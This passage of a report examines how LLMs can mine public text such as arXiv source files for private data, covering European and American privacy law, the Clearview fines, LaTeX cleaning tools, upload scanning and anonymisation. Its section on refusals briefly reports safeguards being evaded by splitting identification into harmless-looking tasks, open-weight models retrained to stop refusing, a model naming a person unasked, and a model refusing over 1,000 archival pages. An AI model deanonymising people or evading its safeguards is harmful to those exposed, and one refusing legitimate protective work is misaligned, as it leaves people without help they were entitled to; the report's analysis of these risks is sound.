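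Taken literally, this would make ordinary search engines illegal in Europe, since they index sensitive facts about millions of people. The Court avoided this in 2019 by ruling that a search engine only has to check such results when the person concerned asks. It is unclear whether someone who runs an LLM over a public archive would get the same leniency, because they can instruct the LLM to look specifically for health information, which a search engine indexes along with everything else.

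Dubniczky and colleagues rely on the GDPR's exception for data "manifestly made public". They also cite an exemption in the Common Rule, the American rules on federally funded research with human subjects. That exemption can spare a study of public information from ethics review, but it doesn't provide a legal basis for processing personal data under the GDPR.

Dubniczky and colleagues use the European exception for information that a person has "manifestly" made public. This conflicts with their own argument that authors did not mean to publish what is in their LaTeX comments. They add that an author may formally agree to distribution without being aware of what they are releasing. If so, it is hard to see how the author "manifestly" made the information public.

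The Facebook ruling makes the conflict worse. The judges ruled that people who click "Like" or "Share" on a website, or enter information there, manifestly make the data public only if they have explicitly chosen beforehand to let an unlimited number of people see them. If they make that choice through settings, they must have chosen the settings "with full knowledge of the facts". In Pennekamp and colleagues' survey of arXiv authors, only 41% said they had known that their source files were available and what that implied.

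The researchers have a possible defence. Uploading a paper to arXiv is a deliberate act of publication, unlike clicking a button while reading a website, and the upload includes the source files. A court might hold authors responsible for knowing what they upload. But this defence covers only what authors reveal about themselves, because the exception requires that the person concerned made the data public. A submitting author can't do that for a co-author, a reviewer or a survey participant.

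The study probably didn't need this exception for most of its results, because passwords, phone numbers and quarrels about methods are not usually sensitive data under Article 9. Even where the exception applies, the searcher still needs one of the six ordinary legal bases. The search may well have been legal, but the reason given for it is weak. A public-interest task or legitimate interest would have been a better justification, together with the separate exception for scientific research where sensitive data came up.

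People who have clearly made one fact about themselves public keep legal protection for their other data. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, had already sued Facebook's owner over targeted advertising when he mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. According to SCL's *Court of Justice of the European Union rules in another case brought by Max Schrems*, the judges accepted that he might have manifestly made his orientation public and left that question to the Austrian courts. But the statement did not entitle the company to combine other data about his orientation from elsewhere to show him advertisements, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024). The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent that finds one public remark about a person's health and then searches for the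 rest of their medical history.

### What arXiv's terms settle

arXiv's terms put the responsibility on authors. Dubniczky and colleagues quote the submission agreement, in which authors grant a "non-exclusive, perpetual, irrevocable" licence to distribute their work, including the source files. Under the privacy policy, submitters must also ensure that publishing the article violates nobody's rights, including privacy rights. The researchers conclude that if authors ignore arXiv's advice to tidy their files, any exposure is a preventable consequence of their own choice.

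The licence is mainly about copyright. It lets arXiv keep distributing a file even if the author regrets uploading it, but it is an agreement between arXiv and the author and can't waive a third person's rights. If a comment reveals a colleague's illness, the privacy policy gives arXiv a reason to blame the submitter but does little to help the colleague. It also doesn't give outsiders a legal basis under the GDPR for searching the files.

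Dubniczky and colleagues point out that the most serious leaks, such as open files of survey answers with email addresses, could trigger Article 34 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to tell people about high-risk breaches of their data. This duty would usually fall on the university that ran the survey, which may not know about the breach unless someone searches the source files and tells it.

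### The Dutch fine on Clearview

Regulators have tested these rules most directly on Clearview AI, the company behind InquiryIQ, because it takes its photos of faces from public websites. The Dutch regulator ruled against Clearview on 16 May 2024, according to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a summary from the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's data protection regulators. The regulator found that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting the photos, was illegally processing biometric data, had not properly informed people, and had ignored two people who asked what data it held on them. It fined the company €30.5 million and issued four orders to stop the violations, with further penalties for disobeying them.

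Clearview said it served only intelligence and investigation services outside the EU, according to Fortune (2024). The head of the Dutch authority replied that this was "bad enough". Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024) reports that the company never formally objected to the decision and so lost its right to appeal. Clearview's chief legal officer called the fine unlawful and "unenforceable".

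The second claim has been accurate so far. Werner (2024) added in an August 2025 update to *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* that Clearview had not paid and that an additional €5.1 million penalty was accruing. France had fined the company €20 million in 2022 and fined it again in May 2023 for not paying. Clearview kept collecting photos despite the fines.

A fine that nobody can collect doesn't make searches more expensive. The Dutch authority had more power over Clearview's potential customers, and it warned Dutch companies that using the service was also illegal. Those companies have offices and bank accounts in the Netherlands, so they have reason to comply. European law can therefore close much of the European market to such a service, but it does little to protect a Dutch person when an American police department searches their photo.

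### Changes to the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus to simplify the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. None of the changes to the GDPR has become law. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two sides will negotiate (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

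The European Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that data someone could use to identify an individual would no longer automatically have counted as personal. That could have helped a company that collected pseudonymous posts and claimed it could not identify the writers, even if an AI agent could identify some of them. The member states rejected the change, with support from the EU's data protection authorities.

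The member states were less consistent about AI. According to a discussion paper from the Council of the EU, the Commission had proposed a new article on processing personal data in "the development and operation of AI systems" on the basis of legitimate interest. The member states explicitly opposed it in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but in October they accepted a version of it.

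Schrems's campaign group noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) that the new text would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. On that reading, it would be easier for a company to justify having an LLM search people's old posts than having an employee read them. Courts might avoid this strange result by interpreting the article narrowly. White describes the changes more mildly, as clarifications that keep safeguards. People would retain the right to object, but that right is of little use to someone who doesn't know about the search. The text may still change, since members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking*.

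### Public information in American law

American privacy laws for companies come mostly from the states, and they generally exempt public information. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see and delete the personal information a business holds about them, but its definition of personal information excludes anything "publicly available". This includes government records and information that the business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. It can also include what someone told another person without restricting it to a specific audience. Virginia has a very similar exemption.

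The European exception depends on whether the person chose to make the data public, while California's depends largely on what the business could reasonably believe. A business that finds an author's phone number in an arXiv comment can reasonably believe that the author published it, since the author uploaded the file to a public website. The comment is therefore probably "publicly available" in California, even though it is probably not "manifestly made public" in Europe. The Act applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $25 million in annual revenue, so it doesn't bind a lone fraudster or a university researcher.

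The exemption doesn't cover biometric information that a business collects without a person's knowledge. In 2022, California's attorney general also concluded that inferences a business draws to profile someone are personal information, even if they come from public facts. If courts agree, a Californian could ask a dossier company to disclose its inferences about them, such as an affair inferred from two public photos, even though the photos are exempt.

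Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect scans of people's faces, and this led to a class action against Clearview. The settlement gave the people whose faces Clearview collected a share of the company's value, and so a financial interest in its success. Biometric Update puts the share at $51.75 million, based on a valuation of $225 million. A court approved the settlement over the objections of attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia.

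Otherwise, Americans must rely mainly on laws about what a searcher does before or after reading. The federal stalking law applies to someone who repeatedly uses the internet to harass or intimidate a person, if this causes fear or substantial emotional distress. A dossier can be evidence of a stalker's intent, but compiling one in secret is usually not enough for a conviction.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that hiQ probably didn't violate this law by collecting profiles that LinkedIn showed to everyone, though a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. It is therefore probably legal to read a password in a public comment, but not to log in with it. Links to shared folders are harder to classify, because the folders have no password to bypass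 but their owners clearly didn't mean to invite strangers.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act may be the most useful of the three against dossiers because it covers public information too. It applies to companies that supply reports on people for decisions about jobs, credit or insurance. These companies must follow reasonable procedures to make the reports as accurate as possible. That could be difficult for a seller of AI dossiers, since 97% of Paleka and colleagues' volunteers found an error in their own dossiers. An employer must get an applicant's permission for such a report and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it.

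But the law was written when employers bought background checks from someone else. An employer who has an AI agent search the web directly is probably not covered, because nobody has supplied a report. The company behind the agent is arguably the supplier, though it may reply that it only sells a tool.

### Free inquiry and the harm of compilation

Defenders of searching public text say that it is a form of inquiry, and that a fact anyone may read doesn't become forbidden because a machine finds it faster. American courts have often sided with them. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper could not be punished for printing the name of a rape victim it had found in a police report left in a public press room. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions, and treated creating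 and sharing information as speech.

There is also a practical argument against banning machine searches of public documents. DW used machine comparison to find survivors' names that the Justice Department had failed to redact, and in both arXiv studies, researchers warned authors about passwords that anyone could have copied. A ban would stop journalists and researchers from doing this work but would not stop thieves, who would then be more likely to find exposed data first.

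The opposing view is that a compilation can do harm that none of its parts could do alone. The Supreme Court relied on this idea in 1989 when it let the FBI withhold rap sheets. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice similarly reasoned that searching for someone's name on Google produces a profile from facts that would otherwise have been very hard to connect, so Google may have to remove a result even if the original page is lawful. Paleka and colleagues think the same concern now calls for legal limits on AI profiling. They include free speech among the things at risk, since people who expect a government to compile everything they post may decide not to post.

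In 2021, Clearview argued before an Illinois judge that the First Amendment protected its use of public photos. The judge accepted that making face scans from the photos deserved some protection as speech, but let the case continue because the state had a strong interest in protecting people from secret identification.

Privacy law can restrict the bulk publication of public records even when they contain no biometric data. In 2002, the Finnish company Satakunnan Markkinapörssi published the income and assets of 1.2 million people from public tax records, and a partner company offered to send anyone's details by text message. The Finnish authorities banned publication on this scale, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the ban did not violate freedom of expression. The tax records stayed public, and journalists could still look people up and write about them.

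The Finnish approach would let people keep reading public documents while limiting what they may compile from them. It was easy to enforce against a newspaper with 1.2 million entries because the compilation was public. But an AI agent can write one dossier at a time for a customer who keeps it private, and a regulator may never find out that the dossier exists.

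## Cleaning documents, scanning uploads and refusing requests

Privacy law does little against a searcher who works alone and keeps the results private. Technical defences don't depend on catching anyone, and they work best before publication, when only the author and a few colleagues have a copy.

### Cleaning LaTeX files

arXiv recommends two tools for removing comments from source files. One is a single-line script. The other is arxiv_latex_cleaner (ALC), which Google researchers wrote and which also deletes unused files. Pennekamp and colleagues, who carried out the census of arXiv's hidden content, tested both of these and four other cleaners on nine small test cases. These included a percent sign that belongs to the visible text and a remark placed after the end of the document. None of the six handled every case correctly, and one crashed on an ordinary comment block.

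The researchers then tried the tools on the 2.32 million papers that still compile with current software. The table shows four of the older tools and the researchers' own tool, ALC-NG.

| Tool | Papers it helped | Papers it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Single-line script | 95% | 4.2% |
| ALC | 91% | 19% |
| arXiv Cleaner | 80% | 80% |
| Submission Sanitizer & Flattener | 69% | 85% |
| ALC-NG | 98% | 15% |

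A tool "helped" a paper if it removed something and the paper still compiled, even if other hidden text remained. It "broke" a paper if it crashed, stopped the paper from compiling or changed how the PDF looked. Some papers are in both columns because they still compiled but looked different.

Both of the tools that arXiv recommends use regular expressions, which suit LaTeX badly. Suppose a paper prints a line of computer code:

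`if (x % 2 == 0)`

The single-line script treats everything after the percent sign as a comment and leaves only `if (x %`, so the published program is wrong. The script also misses private remarks that have no percent sign. An author who writes notes with a `\note` command might have this line:

`\note{Ask {\em Kim} first}`

A simple regular expression that deletes everything from `\note` to the next closing brace stops after "Kim". It leaves behind the word "first" and a stray brace, and the brace will probably stop the paper from compiling. An expression that deletes up to the last brace on the line may remove part of the paper. To remove only the note, a program has to match each opening brace to its closing brace.

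ALC also uses regular expressions to identify which files a paper needs. It deleted too many or too few files in half of the papers. One example is a well-known paper about GPT-4 that drew attention in 2023 when readers found cut passages in its source files. When Pennekamp and colleagues ran ALC on those files, it removed the embarrassing comments but also deleted a file the paper needed, altered some printed code and left several unused files in place. An author who finds just before a deadline that the cleaned paper won't compile may well upload the original.

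ALC-NG first compiles the paper and has LaTeX record every file it reads. It then discards the files that LaTeX didn't read, except those in arXiv's folder for supplementary material and a few others that arXiv uses. Next, the parser from the census turns the text into a syntax tree, which shows where each command begins and ends, so ALC-NG can remove a whole note, however many braces it contains, without removing percent signs from printed code. It can also run ExifTool to strip metadata from images and PDFs. Finally, it compares the old and new PDFs pixel by pixel.

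ALC-NG passed all nine tests. This is better evidence of thorough cleaning than the 98% in the table, because the single-line script, which removes only the simplest comments, scores almost as high. After cleaning with ALC-NG, 87% of PDFs looked identical to the originals. This is consistent with the 15% of broken papers if about 2% no longer compiled and the 87% covers only the papers that did, since 0.98 × 0.87 is about 85%.

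A single author can tolerate that error rate, because the comparison shows whether anything has changed. The rate is too high for an archive to clean every paper automatically. arXiv publishes more than 20,000 papers a month, so ALC-NG would break about 3,000 of them. According to *ALC NG*, the tool's page, removing metadata is also optional, so an author who skips that step may still publish the coordinates where a photo was taken.

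Few authors use a cleaner. Of the 112 authors who completed Pennekamp and colleagues' survey, 28% had heard of one and 11% used one regularly. ALC leaves a recognisable trace when it fails to remove a certain kind of comment, and the researchers found this trace in only 538 submissions, about 0.1% of those since ALC's release. The true share of submissions cleaned with ALC must be higher, because it leaves no such trace in papers without that kind of comment.

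About 9% of the respondents said they had cleaned their files before uploading them. Their files contained 36% fewer unique comments than the other respondents' files. All of these files still had problems, but the researchers had written only to authors whose files had problems, so the survey left out anyone whose cleaning had fully worked.

### Scanning at upload

An archive could check every submission without relying on authors to install anything. Dubniczky and colleagues recommend that platforms scan uploads for passwords and personal data and show authors the results before publication. They also want platforms to warn authors that source files are hard to retract, offer to strip comments and unused files, and consider restricting access to the source files of high-risk submissions.

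The cost would be tiny. Dubniczky and colleagues paid $50.40 to have an LLM read the comments of 100,000 submissions. At that rate, reading a month's worth of new ones would cost

20,000 × $50.40 / 100,000 ≈ $10.

arXiv could run an open-weight model itself if it did not want to send unpublished text to another company. Pennekamp and colleagues took 580 hours on two graphics cards to process 2.7 million submissions. At that rate, 20,000 submissions would take a little over four hours.

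False alarms are also easier for an archive to handle than for a thief. Dubniczky and colleagues' model flagged 9.9% of submissions, which would be about 2,000 a month. A thief would have to check each one, whereas arXiv could show the flagged lines to the paper's author, who would usually know at a glance whether they were private.

Authors who see too many warnings about harmless content may start to ignore them. Warning only about passwords would avoid this, since at the rate Dubniczky and colleagues found, about nine authors a month would get a warning, plus any false alarms. But a scan limited to passwords would miss the quarrels and peer reviews, and authors who got no warning might assume their files were clean.

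Dubniczky and colleagues reported the problem to arXiv on 12 December 2025. arXiv replied four days later that it had passed the report to the relevant teams. Pennekamp and colleagues write that arXiv is not currently considering further changes to deal with hidden information.

arXiv had already made one relevant change. In April 2025, before any of the researchers wrote to it, it introduced a new submission system that flags files the paper may not need and asks the author to review them, as *Legacy Submission System*, an arXiv help page, explains. Pennekamp and colleagues found that the system checks only the top folder of a submission, and they saw no noticeable drop in hidden content during the rest of 2025. Even a perfect version would leave most of the problem. Deleting every unused file would have removed a third of the photo locations and a fifth of the links, but only 5.9% of the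 unique comments.

arXiv's current instructions, *TeX Submissions*, tell authors to tidy their files and to leave out referee letters and backups. They describe no scan for passwords or personal data. arXiv does delete files and folders whose names begin with a full stop when it announces a paper. This should catch Git histories, which are normally in a folder called `.git`, but the census still found complete ones in 74 submissions. The rule may be newer than those papers, or the authors may have stored the histories under another name.

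People at arXiv are unlikely to do this checking by hand. Gault (2026) reported in October that submissions had doubled in two years and that arXiv was limiting them because its moderators could not keep up. That workload is a reason to put off new projects, but also a reason to automate the check and leave the decisions to authors. Cleaning the papers that still compile would also free 658 gigabytes of storage.

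### Anonymising text that people need to read

Deleting the hidden parts of a LaTeX file removes nothing that readers need. Forum posts, court judgments and doctors' letters have no such text, so anonymising them means changing words that readers will see.

Removing names and places is not enough, because it leaves clues like the "hook turn" that revealed Melbourne in Staab and colleagues' example. The same team later proposed a method in which one LLM guesses the writer's traits and points out the clues it used, another rewrites those clues, and the process repeats. The hook turn might become "a slow junction". The team reported that this protected writers better than commercial tools and left the text more useful.

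This method removes only the clues that the guessing model detects. If it processes one post at a time, it will also miss clues that identify someone only when combined with the rest of the account.

In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested the more common approach of finding and replacing identifying details. They combined 13 detectors, including several LLMs, and replaced anything that at least one flagged. The table gives recall for people's names and the share of other text that the detectors did not flag.

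| Documents | Recall for names | Other text left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 400 German hospital letters | 99.98% | 87% |
| 1,268 court judgments | 99.6% | 85% |
| 5,994 news and other texts in English, Chinese and Arabic | 93.5% | 93% |
| 58,636 Enron emails | 99.1% | 62% |

Detectors with high recall for names can still miss names in many documents. They missed a name in one of the 400 hospital letters, 47 of the court judgments, and 790 of the news and other texts. They did worst in Arabic, where recall was 88% for names and 61% for identifying details overall.

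The result for the hospital letters is probably too good. Another team had already anonymised them, so Maier and colleagues had to insert invented names for the detectors to find. Real letters contain nicknames, misspellings and relatives mentioned in passing. The researchers also left dates unchanged on purpose, although dates can identify a patient. (The AI agent in the dossier study uncovered an affair by comparing dates.)

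In the emails, the detectors changed more than a third of the harmless text. Maier and colleagues also tried replacing only what at least two detectors flagged. This left more text intact, but recall for names fell to 83% and the number of visible names rose from 152 to 1,816.

The researchers tested whether someone could still link the emails to people by comparing the words around each replaced name with the words around the same person's name in other emails. On the original text, this method ranked the right person first, out of 3,697, for 72% of queries. After replacement, the figure fell to 0.9%, or 3.9% if the attacker first trained on examples. When two detectors had to agree, the untrained attack succeeded 5.1% of the time. Maier (2026) concludes in a newsletter, also called *The Text Beside the Image*, that publishers should spend their money on finding more identifiers rather than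 on better ways to replace them.

That advice is sound for this kind of attack, but comparing nearby words is much cruder than what Lermen and colleagues' agents do. An agent would read that the writer ran a gas trading desk in a certain city and look for people who fit that description. The study includes no test with web search, so 3.9% is not an upper limit on what a determined searcher could achieve.

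One of the tests did use an LLM to identify people. It gave the model a passage with a person's name replaced and had it pick the right name out of ten, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

| Documents | Name replaced by another name | Name replaced by "[PERSON]" |
|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 11% | 34% |
| News and other texts | 29% | 63% |
| Hospital letters | 8.5% | 12% |

The model probably did better on the news texts and judgments because its training data included them, or articles about the same people. It can use that data to identify a person whose name has been replaced with a neutral label, but a false name misleads it. The hospital letters are not public, so the model had no such data to draw on.

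False names are therefore better protection against a careless searcher, but a searcher who knows about the method can replace them with neutral labels and get the second column's results. False names also have to be convincing. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) points out that poor ones can help an attacker pick out real names that the detectors missed.

How much usefulness the text loses depends on how people want to use it. In the hospital letters, a program that extracts the names of medicines scored 0.371 on the original text and 0.346 after heavy replacement with false names. The score for recognising which section of a letter a passage belongs to fell from 0.749 to 0.677 with false names and to 0.711 with neutral labels. Many medical researchers would accept these small losses. A historian reading the Enron emails to find out who knew what would lose much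 more, because that work depends on the names.

### Asking the model to refuse

The companies that run LLMs can also refuse to help with a search. In late 2025, the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbade violating other people's privacy. OpenAI banned profiling people or spreading their private information without permission, Anthropic banned collecting details such as unlisted contact information or health data without permission, and Google banned tracking people without their consent.

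Such rules are hard to apply to information that is already public. A journalist checking a minister's business interests and a stalker looking for a former partner may type nearly the same request. Even people who had just read their own dossiers disagreed about what an assistant should do, although more favoured refusal than help.

A model can refuse only if it recognises what it is doing. In Lermen and colleagues' method for matching accounts, one step summarises a person's posts and another compares two short profiles. Companies do both every day for harmless reasons. Li reported that splitting the work of identifying interviewees into harmless-looking tasks got around existing safeguards. In Ko and colleagues' test with two tables, nobody asked the models to identify anyone, so they had no such request to refuse, but Claude 4.5 still named the person in most cases.

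Refusals can also hinder people trying to protect others. When Carlini and colleagues used an LLM to transcribe the Kennedy files, it refused on more than 1,000 page images. If it refused because it detected sensitive data, those were the pages the National Archives most needed to check before publication.

Providers can detect more misuse by monitoring accounts than by judging single requests. An account that summarises 50,000 strangers' posts and then compares the summaries with LinkedIn profiles stands out, even if each step looks ordinary. Monitoring could make mass searches riskier for fraudsters, but it would do little against a stalker, who makes only a few requests about one person.

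None of this binds someone who downloads an open-weight model. The model's maker can't see the requests or cut off access, and other people can retrain the model to stop it from refusing. Open-weight models did about as well as the best closed ones on Dubniczky and colleagues' benchmark and in Wen and Li's simulated interviews, so the searcher gives up little by switching. Companies that host open-weight models can set their own rules, but a searcher with two good graphics cards can run the models without a host.

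Refusals still have some value, although they will not stop organised criminals or governments. Many people tempted to look into a neighbour or a former partner will use whatever chatbot is already on their phone, and some will give up if it refuses.

### What authors can't take back

Low-cost automated reading favours a document's author over a thief while the document is still private. The author can use the same model as the thief, knows which remarks are harmless and can delete the rest before anyone else sees them. After publication, the author has to edit or remove every copy, because a thief can use any that remains.

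Pennekamp and colleagues describe a submission whose unused files contained many valid login tokens. The authors removed them in a later version, but anyone could still download the first. Seven authors whom the researchers warned replied that they had uploaded a clean version, apparently without realising that the earlier one was still public. Withdrawing a paper doesn't help either, because the earlier versions and their source files stay available.

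arXiv will take down source files if an author asks, but it doesn't advertise this option. Even then, copies may remain at the Internet Archive and with anyone who has downloaded arXiv's files in bulk, so Pennekamp and colleagues think that authors probably can't remove published information completely.

Authors can still change a leaked password or close a shared folder, but nobody can take back a remark about a colleague, an illness mentioned in a draft or a set of details that fits only one person. LLMs are best at finding these context-dependent disclosures, and authors who scan an old archive for them can only learn that they are exposed.

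Later models can also find what earlier ones missed. As an invented example, suppose that a model finds 60% of the sensitive passages in an archive, and that each new model finds 60% of what is left. After three searches, the share found is

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%.

Searching all of arXiv would cost a few thousand dollars at 2025 prices, and repeat searches would probably cost less each time. If an author checks a file with the best model of 2025 and then publishes it, a better model could still find something the check missed. Anonymised text carries the same risk, because its publisher can test it against today's models but can't recall it when a better one appears.

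An author can allow for this by deleting everything that readers don't need, whether or not a scanner considers it sensitive. A comment removed from the file can't leak, however capable later models are. This works for LaTeX comments, unused drafts and photo metadata, but not for forum posts or medical letters, where the revealing details are often the reason for publishing the text.
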